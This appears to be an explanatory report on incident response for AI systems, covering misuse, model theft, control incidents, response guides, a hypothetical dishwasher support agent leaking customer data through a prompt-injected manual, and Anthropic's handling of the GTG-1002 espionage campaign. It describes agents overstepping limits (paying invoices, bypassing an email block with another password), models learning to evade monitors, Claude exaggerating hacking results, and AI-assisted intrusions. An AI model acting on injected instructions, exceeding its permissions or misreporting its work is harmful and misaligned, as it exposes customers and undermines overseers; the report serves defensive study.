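# Incident response for AI systems: detecting misuse and model theft across deployments

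## What incident response is and why a patch is not enough

Incident response means preparing for, detecting, containing, recovering from and reporting harmful events. The practice comes from computer security, where the event is typically a break-in, data theft or an attack that takes a service offline. Companies that build and sell AI models now also use it when customers commit fraud with a chatbot, rivals copy a model, or AI agents (models connected to tools that let them take actions as well as write text) do damage nobody asked for.

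### An ordinary incident, and one without a flaw

*Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the current guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives seven examples of an incident. In one, an attacker finds a new vulnerability in the appliances a company uses to manage its network and uses it to gain access to the network's communications.

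The response to such an attack follows a familiar course. The company has prepared by listing its devices, keeping clean backups and deciding who may order a shutdown. It detects the intruder, perhaps by noticing a connection outside working hours. It contains the damage by unplugging the appliances and cancelling any passwords the intruder may have seen. The manufacturer finds the faulty code and issues a patch, a corrected piece of the software. The company recovers by installing the patch, repeating the attack to check that it now fails, and putting the appliances back into service. It then reports the incident to any regulators, customers and partners who have a right to know.

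NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) uses nearly the same five stages, with containment under a stage named "respond". (NSA is the National Security Agency and CISA the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that "super intelligence", or SI, is the Trump administration's term for AI.) Older guidance drew the stages as a circle, since the lessons of one incident feed the preparations for the next. Nelson and colleagues gave up the simple circle because recovery now often takes weeks or months, and other people need the lessons before it ends. When the previous edition came out in 2012, responders usually finished within a day or two. Sharing lessons during recovery is different from reporting in the strict sense. NIST's *Information Sharing,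 Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) reserves "incident reporting" for a formal notification to a designated authority, and "information sharing" for the continuing exchange among companies, researchers and governments.

Suppose a man opens a paid chatbot account and says he trains bank staff to recognise fraud. He asks for a convincing letter from a bank's security department, then a warmer version, then a script for the follow-up phone call. The chatbot writes all three. He sends the letters to pensioners, and some of them lose their savings.

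The man in the chatbot case stole no password and exploited no bug, and the servers worked as designed. The case still counts as an incident under the US legal definition that Nelson and colleagues use, which covers violations of "acceptable use policies" as well as break-ins. But all seven of their examples involve an attack on a computer system or someone's account, and this case involved neither. Responders can close the man's account, but they have no faulty code to fix.

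### What a model consists of and where it runs

A language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to calculate a reply. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts the weights, using enormous amounts of text, to improve the model's predictions. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware can run the model.

The company that develops a model or serves it to others is its provider. An organisation that builds a product or service on a provider's model, such as an insurer with an automated claims assistant, is a deployer. The deployer's software usually sends requests to the model and receives answers through an interface called an API. Providers often add classifiers, which are additional, usually smaller models that label requests, answers or whole accounts, for instance as likely misuse, so that the provider can block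 them or pass them to a human reviewer.

A single model can run in several settings at once, and each of these is a deployment:

- **The provider's own app.** The provider runs the model, the user accounts and the classifiers.
- **The provider's API.** A deployer's product stands between the provider and the person who types.
- **A cloud platform.** A large cloud company offers the model to its own customers, under its own contracts and accounts.
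- **A reseller.** A middleman buys access and sells it on, sometimes with many buyers behind one account.
- **The customer's servers.** The provider hands over the weights under contract, and a bank or a ministry, say, runs them on its own machines.
- **Open weights.** The developer publishes the weights for anyone to download and run.

A provider can change the model in its own app overnight, but it cannot change a copy on someone else's computer. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026) sorts AI systems by whether an organisation can observe and control them, and calls those it can neither observe nor control "unmanaged". For the developer, an open-weight model that someone else runs is unmanaged. Deployments between these two cases are awkward because control and visibility are split between organisations, and the split in visibility helps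 an attacker who spreads his work over several providers. Participants in a May 2026 NIST workshop asked for contracts that specify each vendor's duties and who must notify whom, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

### Why there may be nothing to patch

According to a post on Microsoft's security blog, responders usually replay an incident to find the defect. The same input gives the same bad output, so they know the fix works when that output stops appearing. This test is unreliable for a language model, which calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text and normally draws one at random. The same prompt can therefore produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another.

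A short run of clean tests is weak evidence that a fix worked. Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to a certain prompt once in 200 tries, and an engineer makes a change that does nothing. If she then tests the prompt 100 times, she has about a 61 per cent chance of seeing no harmful answer. She would need about 600 tests to bring that chance below 5 per cent. A service that received the prompt a million times would give about 5,000 harmful answers. Engineers can turn the randomness down for a test, but real users will still word the request differently. Microsoft therefore recommends a watch period after every fix, with sustained testing under varied conditions. Investigators face the same difficulty, and ExecutiveGov notes that they may be unable to reproduce the incident they are trying to explain.

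A second obstacle is that the cause may lie in the weights, where no single number corresponds to the bad behaviour as a line of code can to a bug. According to Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems*, training data, later fine-tuning, documents that the system retrieves and the user's own context can combine to produce a failure, and an investigation may narrow these down without isolating one defect. Developers can retrain the model or go back to an earlier version. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, includes automated rollback to "known-safe checkpoints" among the tools that responders need. Rollback works when the fault is new, but it does little about the fraudster's letters, because he abused the model's ability to write a good letter, which every commercially useful earlier version also had.

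The remaining option is filters around the model, which need constant upkeep. Vassilev (2026) makes a mathematical argument for this in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*. According to NIST, where he works, the proof shows that no fixed set of guardrails is universally robust against prompts from an attacker who adapts. It extends Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. NIST concludes that operators should monitor and update continuously. The proof does not establish how long an attacker would need to find a prompt that gets past a filter, and a filter that delays an attacker by a month is still worth having.

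In the network case, responders could lock the intruder out. The fraudster, however, is a paying customer with a valid login, and his requests look much like those of someone who really does train bank staff. If the provider closes his account, he can open another. Tightening its classifiers enough to catch him will also turn away honest customers. Microsoft also points out that AI systems often keep few logs, and keep them briefly, to protect privacy, so investigators may have little evidence of what a user saw.

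Finally, a provider can fix the security flaw that let someone steal a model's weights, but it can't recall the stolen copy. The owner of a flawed router wants the manufacturer's update, but someone who has stolen a model has no reason to install an update from its provider. The stolen copy runs without the provider's classifiers or account checks, and the thief can train it further until it stops refusing requests.

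Microsoft's responders work in three stages rather than relying on one patch. Within the first hour, they block known bad inputs, apply filters or restrict access. Over the next 24 hours, they use automated analysis to extend those blocks to thousands of related items. In the days or weeks after that, they change classifiers and the model itself. Microsoft regards the early block lists as triage and calls them a losing proposition as a permanent solution because adversaries adapt.

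### Where patches still matter

An AI product contains a lot of ordinary software, such as login pages, databases and code libraries from outside suppliers, and any of it can have ordinary flaws. *SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge", 2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, describes a response procedure in which responders who suspect a compromise cancel the agent's credentials, cut its outgoing connections and preserve its logs and memory. They then work out how the attacker got in and close that route. The remedies include patching outside libraries, changing the agent's instructions and removing dangerous tools. A patch will not recover model weights stolen through an unpatched server, but without it the thief can return for the next model.

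The contrast is also less sharp because conventional security has never relied on patches alone. Phishing, in which an attacker tricks people into giving up their passwords, is another of the seven examples that Nelson and colleagues give, and no software update can fully prevent people from being deceived. Email companies and banks have long used filters, account closures and human review to deal with abusive customers, and AI providers can borrow most of these methods.

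Sources disagree about how well the conventional response cycle applies to AI. The Japan AI Safety Institute holds that patching alone is insufficient for AI but that the stages remain valid, and that only the measures within each stage need changing or supplementing. NIST's report on the May workshop, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), is more pessimistic. As quoted by MeriTalk, it says that life cycles built for conventional software "may fracture or be incomplete". The Japanese position seems better supported. Responders still have to detect a fraudster, stop him and tell his victims, in roughly that order, but they can no longer assume that recovery ends with a test proving the problem is gone. Practice lags behind both views. *AI Security Priorities* describes current responses as fragmented and sometimes improvised, although response guides for AI have begun to appear, including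 *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry body.

### Misuse, model theft and control incidents

**Misuse** is the use of a model for harmful or forbidden ends by someone with access to it. The fraudster is a small example. *AI Incident Management*, a NIST presentation (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), describes a larger one, in which a state uses many accounts with one provider to run hacking operations. Misuse can look different to the victim and the provider. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) notes that some incidents may involve AI only on the attacker's side. A company hacked in such an operation will see a conventional intrusion and may never learn that the attacker used a model. The provider has the prompts but may not know whether the attack succeeded.

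**Model theft** covers two acts, weight theft and unauthorised distillation. Weight theft is the unauthorised copying of a model's weights, as when an employee with access to the server carries the file away. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer collects a strong model's answers to a large number of questions, then trains a second model to answer in the same way. It is a normal method that companies use to make cheaper versions of their own models. It becomes a matter for incident responders when, for example, a competitor sends millions of questions through a provider's API, against the terms of service, and builds a rival product from the answers. The competitor has not taken any files from the provider's computers, and whether this is legally theft is an open question.

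Raunak and Cihon classify these acts differently. They count model theft as an attack on an AI system and distillation as misuse, at least when someone distils a model to obtain an uncensored version. That is reasonable, because a distiller uses ordinary access like any other abusive customer, and a provider will look for both in the same traffic. This report still groups theft and distillation together because both leave a provider's capabilities with someone it can neither monitor nor cut off.

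A **control incident** can happen without anyone intending harm. NIST, NSA and CISA define it as an occurrence in which one or more AI agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures the operator uses to limit the task or ensure human oversight. An example would be an agent assigned to check invoices that also pays them, against its operator's rules and without instructions from anyone. The agencies also define a near-miss, an event that stopped short of a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the AI system is the source of a control incident, whereas a computer system is the target of a conventional one. An event can be both, such as when an agent breaks into another company's network.

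The agencies do not count an action as "uninstructed" if it results from prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. The Japan AI Safety Institute describes a hypothetical case in which hidden text in an outside report causes a company's agent to send out unauthorised shipments. Under the American definition, this is an attack on the agent. If the agent had sent the same shipments without reading any such text, it would have been a control incident. To tell the two apart, responders need a record of everything the agent read as well as what it did.

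## Response guides written for AI systems

Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services wrote in the programme for NIST's May workshop (NIST, 2026) that organisations are deploying AI systems faster than they update their incident response plans. Four documents address that gap. All build on the conventional stages of incident response, but they are written for different readers, and only some contain instructions that a responder could follow today.

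| Document | Intended readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| CoSAI's framework, version 1.0 (October 2025) | Security teams, engineers and managers | Lists of logs to keep, containment measures for each type of AI system, and playbooks (step-by-step procedures) |
| The Japan AI Safety Institute's AI-IRS (January 2026) | Organisations that use AI in their business | A concept for observing and controlling AI systems, with fictional scenarios but no detailed procedures |
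| Ten key practices from NIST, NSA and CISA (October 2026) | Mainly developers who train or evaluate highly capable agents | Voluntary measures for control incidents |
| NIST Internal Report 8621 (November 2026) | Incident response teams in general | Workshop findings and a plan to revise SP 800-61 |

SP 800-61 is the general guide by Nelson and colleagues. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, but has set no deadlines. The ten practices are available now, though CISA intended them for a narrow group of systems, singling out "pre-deployment, cutting edge SI agents with reduced safeguards", according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. CoSAI's lists are the closest fit for an ordinary company with a customer service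 agent.

### What responders do instead of patching

An agent reaches a company's mail, files and databases with credentials, which are keys or tokens that each service checks before it answers. If the company revokes a credential at the service that accepts it, the agent's next request fails wherever the agent is running. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in the NIST workshop warned that isolating one machine may not be enough, because an agent can work through several connected services. Revoking a credential also stops anything else that uses it, and a company without a list of its credentials will learn what depends on them only when those systems fail. Saul (2026) therefore advises drawing up the list before an incident, including service accounts and the tokens that one system passes to another. Revocation doesn't bring back data that has already left, and it may also leave in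 place things the agent set up while the credential worked, such as a new app with its own access.

Responders can also leave the agent running with fewer permissions. An agent that handles refunds might still be allowed to read orders but not to issue payments. The workshop report calls this "authorization-scoped containment" because responders restrict what the agent may do rather than isolate a machine. CoSAI similarly recommends disabling an agent's tools and checking that it has no more access than its task requires. Employees then have to do the work that the agent no longer can. The approach also depends on controls built in advance. The Japan AI Safety Institute wants designers to make each outside service and memory function separately controllable, through an interface that a malfunctioning agent cannot affect. Even with such controls, responders can remove too few permissions,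 since an agent that can still read customer records and send messages can leak those records.

Rolling back means replacing the current model, instructions or settings with an earlier version. It takes little time if the company kept one, but it also removes every improvement made since, possibly including security fixes. Responders need to know when the problem began, or they may restore a version that already had it. The US agencies recommend rebuilding from verified copies of the weights, the surrounding software and the tool settings, according to National Law Review. A deployer that uses a model through an API can return only to versions that the provider still offers.

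Sometimes the problem lies in the material a model reads rather than in the model itself. Many systems use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a collection of documents and adds the relevant passages to the prompt. Some agents also have a memory, which stores notes from earlier conversations for use in later ones. An attacker who plants a false instruction in either place can influence the agent long after the original conversation ends. Deleting a poisoned document may not remove the instruction, since the search index can hold a separate copy and the agent may have written its own summary. In CoSAI's playbook for poisoned memory, responders isolate the session, compare suspicious notes with earlier harmless ones, and delete or relabel the bad ones. If they can't tell which notes are bad, they may have to wipe the whole memory, including legitimate information from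 customers. Deleting notes also destroys evidence unless someone copies them first.

Retraining is slower and more expensive. Engineers have to find the harmful examples, remove them from the training data, train the model again from an earlier point, and repeat the safety and performance tests. They may not be able to find the examples. In one of the Japanese institute's fictional scenarios, mislabelled data enters a model's additional training and the model begins to give wrong business instructions. The company that did the training lacks the logs to show what data it used, so nobody establishes the cause. Retraining can also make matters worse. If a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it breaking a rule, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of following the rule. The US agencies ask for "training-safe recovery", which neither reinforces the behaviour nor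 makes it harder to detect.

The most drastic measure is to take the service offline. This stops new harm through that service, but it doesn't recover data already sent or undo promises a chatbot has already made. In CoSAI's sample division of duties, engineers take the model offline, lawyers advise, and an incident commander is accountable for the decision. Agreeing on these roles in advance avoids arguments about them during an incident.

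The guides differ on how readily to shut a system down. The Japan AI Safety Institute treats a full shutdown as a sign of poor preparation. Its example is a call-centre chatbot that starts telling customers all returns are free because an attacker has altered a document it consults. A poorly prepared company suspends the chatbot after returns have swamped its warehouse, while a well-prepared one switches to a backup copy of the document and keeps the chatbot running. The US agencies, by contrast, want operators to shut down affected agents automatically, pause similar ones and restart only after checking that containment works. Both positions make sense for their intended readers. A developer that pauses a test loses time and computing power, and may not yet know what its agent can do, whereas a retailer that turns off customer support turns away customers. Saul suggests a decision tree that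 considers both the harm from shutting down and the harm from doing nothing, including a question about what a company can isolate without breaking its business.

### From alert to recovery: a leaking support agent

Suppose a dishwasher company has an AI support agent that reads customers' emails, searches a library of repair manuals, looks up customer records and sends replies. Outside repair firms can add manuals to the library. An attacker uploads a manual with hidden instructions for the agent to email a list of recent buyers to an outside address and to remember that address as a "warranty partner". When a customer later writes about a leaking door, the agent finds the manual, follows the hidden instructions and sends the names and addresses of 200 people to the attacker.

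**Alert.** The company has planted a canary in its database, a fictitious customer whose record no genuine enquiry would require. The US agencies recommend canaries for catching agents that have exceeded their intended bounds. The agent's list includes the fictitious customer, so the database raises an alarm. To interpret the alarm, responders need the database's access log, with the time and the account that made the request, and a session number that connects the request to the agent's own records.

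**Analysis.** The responders use the session number to find the customer's email, the documents the agent retrieved, its tool calls (the requests it sent to the database and the mail system) and its replies. CoSAI recommends logging all of these, along with the model version. The responders find the hidden text in the manual. They need the manual as the agent read it, since the attacker may have replaced it by now. They also need the original replies, since a rerun may not reproduce them.

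**Containment.** CoSAI's playbook for prompt injection fits this case badly. Responders suspend the session if the harmful instruction comes from a user, but if it comes from a retrieved document, they only filter or re-rank the document, then alert the security team and log the event. The agent would keep its access to the mail system and the customer database, and the attacker's address would stay in its memory. CoSAI's general advice to disable an agent's tools works better here. Responders turn off outgoing email, revoke the database token and block the manual. To do this, they need a current record of the agent's credentials and permissions. Employees answer the emails in the meantime.

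CoSAI also recommends making forensic copies before containment, but responders should not let a leak continue while they copy files. Turning off the mail tool takes seconds and destroys nothing, so it can come first. They should then copy the memory, the search index and the agent's settings before deleting anything.

**Scope.** The responders now look for other victims. The memory log shows when the agent saved the attacker's address. The mail server's log shows that the agent later sent that address the details of 12 more customers, all of whom had asked about warranties, bringing the total to 212 people. The responders also search the retrieval logs to see whether any other agent, such as an assistant for the sales team, read the manual. The US agencies recommend investigating similar agents.

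**Removal.** The responders delete the manual, its entry in the search index and the false memory, and issue new credentials. They also check whether the manual or the conversations have entered any training data, which requires a record of where that data came from. If neither has, retraining is unnecessary. The most useful change is to restrict the agent's permissions so that it can open only the record of the customer who wrote in and reply only to that customer. Someone may still trick the agent with another document, but the trick will expose far less.

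**Recovery.** Engineers build a realistic test copy from the saved model version, instructions and settings, with fictitious customers. They replay the attack against it many times, in different wordings, to check that the alarm sounds and the shut-off works. The company then restores the agent for a few customers under closer monitoring, and a manager signs a record of the remaining risk. These steps do not recover the list from the attacker, and the company must also inform the 212 customers and any authority the law requires.

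### Whether the leak is a control incident

The leak meets most of the US agencies' definition of a control incident, because the agent's action was significant and broke the operator's policy. The definition includes implicit policies, so this holds even if the dishwasher company never wrote a rule against its agent emailing customer lists to strangers.

But the action was not "uninstructed", because the agencies exclude anything directed by "any adversarial source", and whoever wrote the hidden text was one. The leak therefore counts as an attack on the agent, as do the unauthorised shipments in the Japanese institute's scenario.

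The answer would be the opposite if an honest repair firm had written in its manual, for human readers, that the shop should send a list of affected owners to the manufacturer's recall office. If the agent read this while answering a question about a door and sent the list, the leak would be a control incident, because no adversary was involved and the operator gave no such order. The logs of the two leaks would look almost the same, so responders have to classify them by judging the intentions of someone they may never identify.

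Mixed cases are even harder. If the company had blocked outgoing email, and the agent had searched its files for another password and used it to send the list, the attacker would have asked for the list but not the break-in. It seems best to count the break-in as a separate, uninstructed action, because the company needs to know that its agent will bypass a block to finish a task, whoever set it.

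TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a column by a co-founder of the security vendor Mitiga, criticises the exclusion of prompt injection as a blind spot. The exclusion is reasonable for a developer studying whether its model oversteps on its own, since counting outside attacks would obscure the answer. It is less useful to the dishwasher company, whose responders must turn off the same tools and cancel the same credentials whether or not prompt injection was involved. They should do this before classifying the incident. Classification still matters for reporting, because the agencies invite voluntary reports specifically on control incidents and near-misses. If NIST divides its revised guide as planned, Part A would cover the attacker's manual, and Part B would probably cover the honest firm's manual.

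### Keeping the evidence

The records needed for an investigation are often spread over several companies, whereas the company in the worked example had every log it needed. When a vendor runs the agent, the vendor holds the record of what the agent read and did, and the customer holds the logs of its own databases and mail. ExecutiveGov reports that workshop participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and commitments to supply evidence. In the Japanese institute's scenarios, the developer of a faulty system keeps insisting that its model is normal, and the customer has no records to check this against.

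Logs also differ in how far responders can trust them. The US agencies want tamper-resistant records that agents cannot reach, covering the model, the software around it, the host computer and the network. They also ask developers to keep records of actions that a safeguard rejected, since a series of blocked attempts may show what an agent was trying to do. The TechRadar column objects that this leaves out the identity layer, the records of which tokens an agent holds and which services have accepted them. The objection is sound for deployers, because the alarm in the dishwasher case came from the database's own log, which would have been accurate even if the agent had given a false account of its actions.

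Many companies delete such logs too soon. According to the same column, logs typically last 90 days, while a false tip that one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. Google took about four months to confirm that its Gemini model had breached three companies, so a victim that relied on Google's warning could already have lost its evidence. Old records can also reveal incidents that nobody noticed at the time. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* describes how Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 past cybersecurity evaluation runs and found three cases in which its models had reached real systems. Two of the affected organisations had not detected the activity themselves.

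Keeping full logs creates a privacy risk, which grows the longer they are stored. A support agent's full log contains customers' names, addresses and complaints, and in the dishwasher case it would contain a second copy of the stolen list. MeriTalk reports that workshop participants recognised the tension between keeping evidence and protecting privacy, and National Law Review advises companies to reconcile evidence preservation with their deletion schedules and privacy duties before an incident. CoSAI suggests setting retention goals when a system is designed, but each company must still make the difficult choice of how much to keep. Companies could partly address the problem by keeping the bare record of tool calls, times and accounts for longer than the text of conversations. Investigators could then still see that the agent had opened 200 records, though perhaps not why.

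The guides also disagree about how far to automate log analysis, which is attractive because there are so many logs. The Japan AI Safety Institute envisages an "AI as an Incident Judge" that works out the cause of an incident and chooses the smallest effective containment. CoSAI warns that attackers can target AI analysis tools too. Hidden text in a repair manual could mislead the model that summarises the logs, just as it misled the support agent. The US agencies want people to verify the key facts, with cross-checks by models from a different family. Human verification is safer but slower, and workshop participants warned that automated attacks and agent failures may outpace human responders. A sensible compromise is to let software shut off tools when it detects one of a few clearly defined signs, such as a request for a canary record, and to have people explain the incident and decide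 when to restart.

### How well tested the advice is

All four documents rest on expert judgement, and none measures whether teams that follow it contain incidents faster or lose less data. The Japan AI Safety Institute calls its system a conceptual framework, and it wrote both the failures and the successes in its scenarios. NIST's report draws on a workshop with more than 400 participants, which suggests wide interest but doesn't test the guidance. According to NIST's agenda, the one-day event consisted of talks, a panel and an hour of group discussions. The ten practices have somewhat firmer support. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they draw on NIST's experience of running secure tests of advanced models, and members of an industry task group gave feedback.

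The closest thing to a trial involved a different guide, CISA's playbook for collaboration on AI security incidents. CISA held two tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through an imaginary incident. The first brought together more than 50 experts from government and industry at a Microsoft office in Virginia, SecurityWeek reported. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tried out a draft of the playbook, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. In-Q-Tel (2026), an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, offers a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure.

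A company can learn from discussions of this kind that nobody knows whom to call or who may turn off a model. To find out whether an alarm would have sounded or whether cancelling a credential would have stopped the agent, it would have to stage the leak on a test system with fictitious customers and time its responders. CoSAI recommends technical drills that measure response times, alongside quarterly tabletop exercises. If companies published the results, others could see which parts of the guides save time.

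## How Anthropic detected an espionage campaign on its own platform

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on Claude Code, its programming agent. Investigators traced it to an espionage campaign against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They named the group behind it GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "generative threat group", Anthropic's label for groups it observes abusing AI) and concluded with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

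The attackers were users of Anthropic's service, and the company had to find them among all the people who use Claude to write and test software. Logan Graham, who heads Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, told Congress that the attackers had compromised neither the company nor the model's internal code, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*.

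### Detection, bans and notices

People chose the targets and approved the main steps, and Claude did an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In one sequence, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a vulnerability and writing code to exploit it. The human operator then spent two to ten minutes reviewing the result before letting Claude proceed. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the work would otherwise have taken about ten people.

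Anthropic says it detected the campaign because the attack was sustained. Lee writes in *The AI-Powered Attack That Breaks Our Detection Model* that detection came within two weeks of the first confirmed offensive activity. An agent can go from a first scan to a working exploit in an afternoon, so two weeks is a long delay.

The investigation took another ten days. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations "as appropriate" and passed information to the authorities. Its analysts used Claude to work through the enormous amount of data. Each ban warns the attackers that someone is watching and may stop investigators from seeing what they do next, but waiting until the investigation was complete would have let the intrusions continue.

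Counting intrusions from Claude's own reports would have given too high a number, because Claude often exaggerated its results to its operators and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of intrusions, which SC Media took to mean three to five organisations, or 10 to 17 per cent of the targets. Some press reports did not clearly separate targets from victims. CyberScoop's article, for example, began by stating that the group had used Claude to breach at least 30 organisations.

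The bans stopped the group from using those accounts but did not remove the access it had already gained to victims' systems. In one intrusion, Claude created a hidden user account on the victim's system, and Anthropic found evidence that the group had handed lasting access to other teams. Only the victim can find and delete a hidden account like this, so being notified mattered more to the organisations already breached than the bans did. Anthropic did not disclose how many organisations it notified or how soon.

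Anthropic published the case on 13 November, about two months after detecting it. A day later it corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests in all, often several per second. The correction matters for detection because any provider would notice an account that sent thousands of requests per second, but several per second shows only that software is sending them, and many honest programmers run agents at that pace. On 26 November the House Homeland Security Committee (2025) asked Anthropic to testify, and the hearing took place on 17 December.

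### What other defenders could use

Critics objected more to how little evidence Anthropic made public than to its response. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that the report contained no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as addresses and domains, that let others find the same attacker. He added that the techniques were standard and that detections for them already existed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quoted another practitioner who made the same complaint about the indicators. Klein replied that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that had information-sharing agreements with it.

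Private sharing makes some sense, since attackers read public reports and can abandon an address as soon as it appears in one. But it leaves out every organisation without an agreement, and a company that the group attacked before Anthropic noticed would have needed those addresses to search its own logs. If Beaumont is right that existing tools already recognise the techniques, defenders lose less by not having the indicators, but they also gain less from the report.

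Outsiders could not check the attribution either. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behaviour of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that matched the aims of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also kept office hours, took weekends off and appeared to stop work during a Chinese holiday. These hours are weak evidence, because other countries share the time zone and a careful impostor could copy the schedule. The overlaps would be stronger evidence, but SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained its method and that no government had yet publicly confirmed the finding. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that a Chinese state group would choose a closely watched American model over a Chinese one, and suggested that the group wanted the publicity.

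An attack's sophistication has also become a less reliable sign of who is behind it. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes a lone activist, scattered criminals and a state espionage operator who each ran campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

Anthropic was more open the following year. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It lists domains, a network address and the names of mobile apps belonging to a fraud network, and it names the malware that a Russian espionage group used. Anthropic still shared some details only with the companies that could act on them. Published technical details may also go out of date faster than they used to. The Russian group had AI agents that checked whether security products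 recognised its malware and rebuilt it when they did, so a published description of one version would soon stop matching the malware in use.

### How monitoring narrows the search

The cases that Anthropic has published suggest a sequence in which each step draws on more evidence than the one before.

Detection begins with classifiers that examine a single exchange. They are fast enough to block a request before the model answers, and Anthropic now uses them on its most capable models to stop prohibited work such as developing ransomware. However, they are poor at recognising harm that only becomes visible across many requests. In the GTG-1002 campaign, each task looked legitimate in isolation. So did each request from a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau, whom Anthropic banned in 2026. He was using Claude for routine price enquiries, tender documents and supplier searches to buy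 goods for what were probably Russian government and defence customers.

A request to scan one company's server is unremarkable, since companies pay security testers to do that. But an account deserves a closer look if its history shows that it scanned the servers of many unrelated organisations in a fortnight, then tried passwords and copied databases. Software can track signs such as the pace of requests, the number of targets and the progress from preparing an attack to working inside a network. The history alone doesn't show whether the organisations agreed to the test, and the software may not connect several accounts that belong to the same group.

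Human investigators can do both by comparing the activity with outside intelligence, looking for accounts with common owners or infrastructure, and asking possible victims what happened. Anthropic linked nine accounts to a group of Russian freelancers who were building software for a swarm of attack drones. Eight of the nine contained only ordinary freelance work, so reviewing any one of those alone would probably have revealed nothing wrong. But investigation takes days, and Anthropic's investigators see only what people do with Claude. When a group divides its work among several providers, each may see too little to recognise the operation.

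Banning an account produces evidence as well as stopping its activity. If similar requests soon arrive from new accounts, investigators know the operation is continuing and can look for links between the new accounts and the old ones. Anthropic banned the operator of a platform for life-science researchers in May 2026, but he returned within days, and his later activity helped explain the platform's purpose.

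After GTG-1002, Anthropic used its findings to improve its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier. Building detectors from past cases lets a provider recognise similar campaigns sooner, but it also skews the detectors towards the kinds of misuse that someone has already caught.

### Why most alarms are false

A provider needs several steps even if its classifiers are very accurate, because malicious accounts are rare. The following numbers are hypothetical.

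Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are malicious. Its detector catches 95 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of the honest ones (its false positive rate). It therefore flags 95 malicious accounts and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged accounts is malicious.

The provider then runs a second check on only the flagged accounts. Among them, it correctly confirms 90 per cent of the malicious accounts and wrongly confirms 1 per cent of the honest ones.

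| Stage | Malicious accounts | Honest accounts | Malicious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All accounts | 100 | 9,999,900 | 0.001% |
| After the detector | 95 | about 10,000 | about 1% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 100 | about 46% |

If each account takes an hour to review, one person would need about five years of full-time work to review every account the detector flags, but less than five weeks to review those that remain after the second check. With the second check, the provider misses about 14 of the 100 malicious accounts instead of 5.

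The calculation assumes that the second check repeats few of the detector's mistakes, which is only plausible if it uses different evidence. If a genuine security tester's prompts trigger the detector, they will probably trigger another classifier that reads the same prompts. If the second check wrongly confirmed 20 per cent of the honest accounts, about 2,000 of them would stay on the reviewers' list, and only 4 per cent of the accounts on it would be malicious. An account's history, payment details or verified employer can help because this information isn't in the prompts.

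The share of correct alarms also depends on how common misuse is. With 1,000 malicious accounts instead of 100, about 9 per cent of the same detector's alarms would be correct. A provider therefore can't promise a certain share of correct alarms without knowing how many malicious accounts it has, which is what it is trying to find out.

An alarm should therefore trigger different measures at different points. Blocking one request by mistake delays an honest programmer by a few minutes, but automatically banning every flagged account would shut out about 10,000 innocent customers to remove 95 guilty ones. Anthropic published no false positive rate for the detectors that caught GTG-1002, so outsiders can't tell how many honest users the detectors affected.

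### What 832 banned accounts can show

The largest set of cases comes from *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Guru, Moix and Klein summarized what each account's user had done, then matched the actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attackers' tactics and techniques. This produced 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques.

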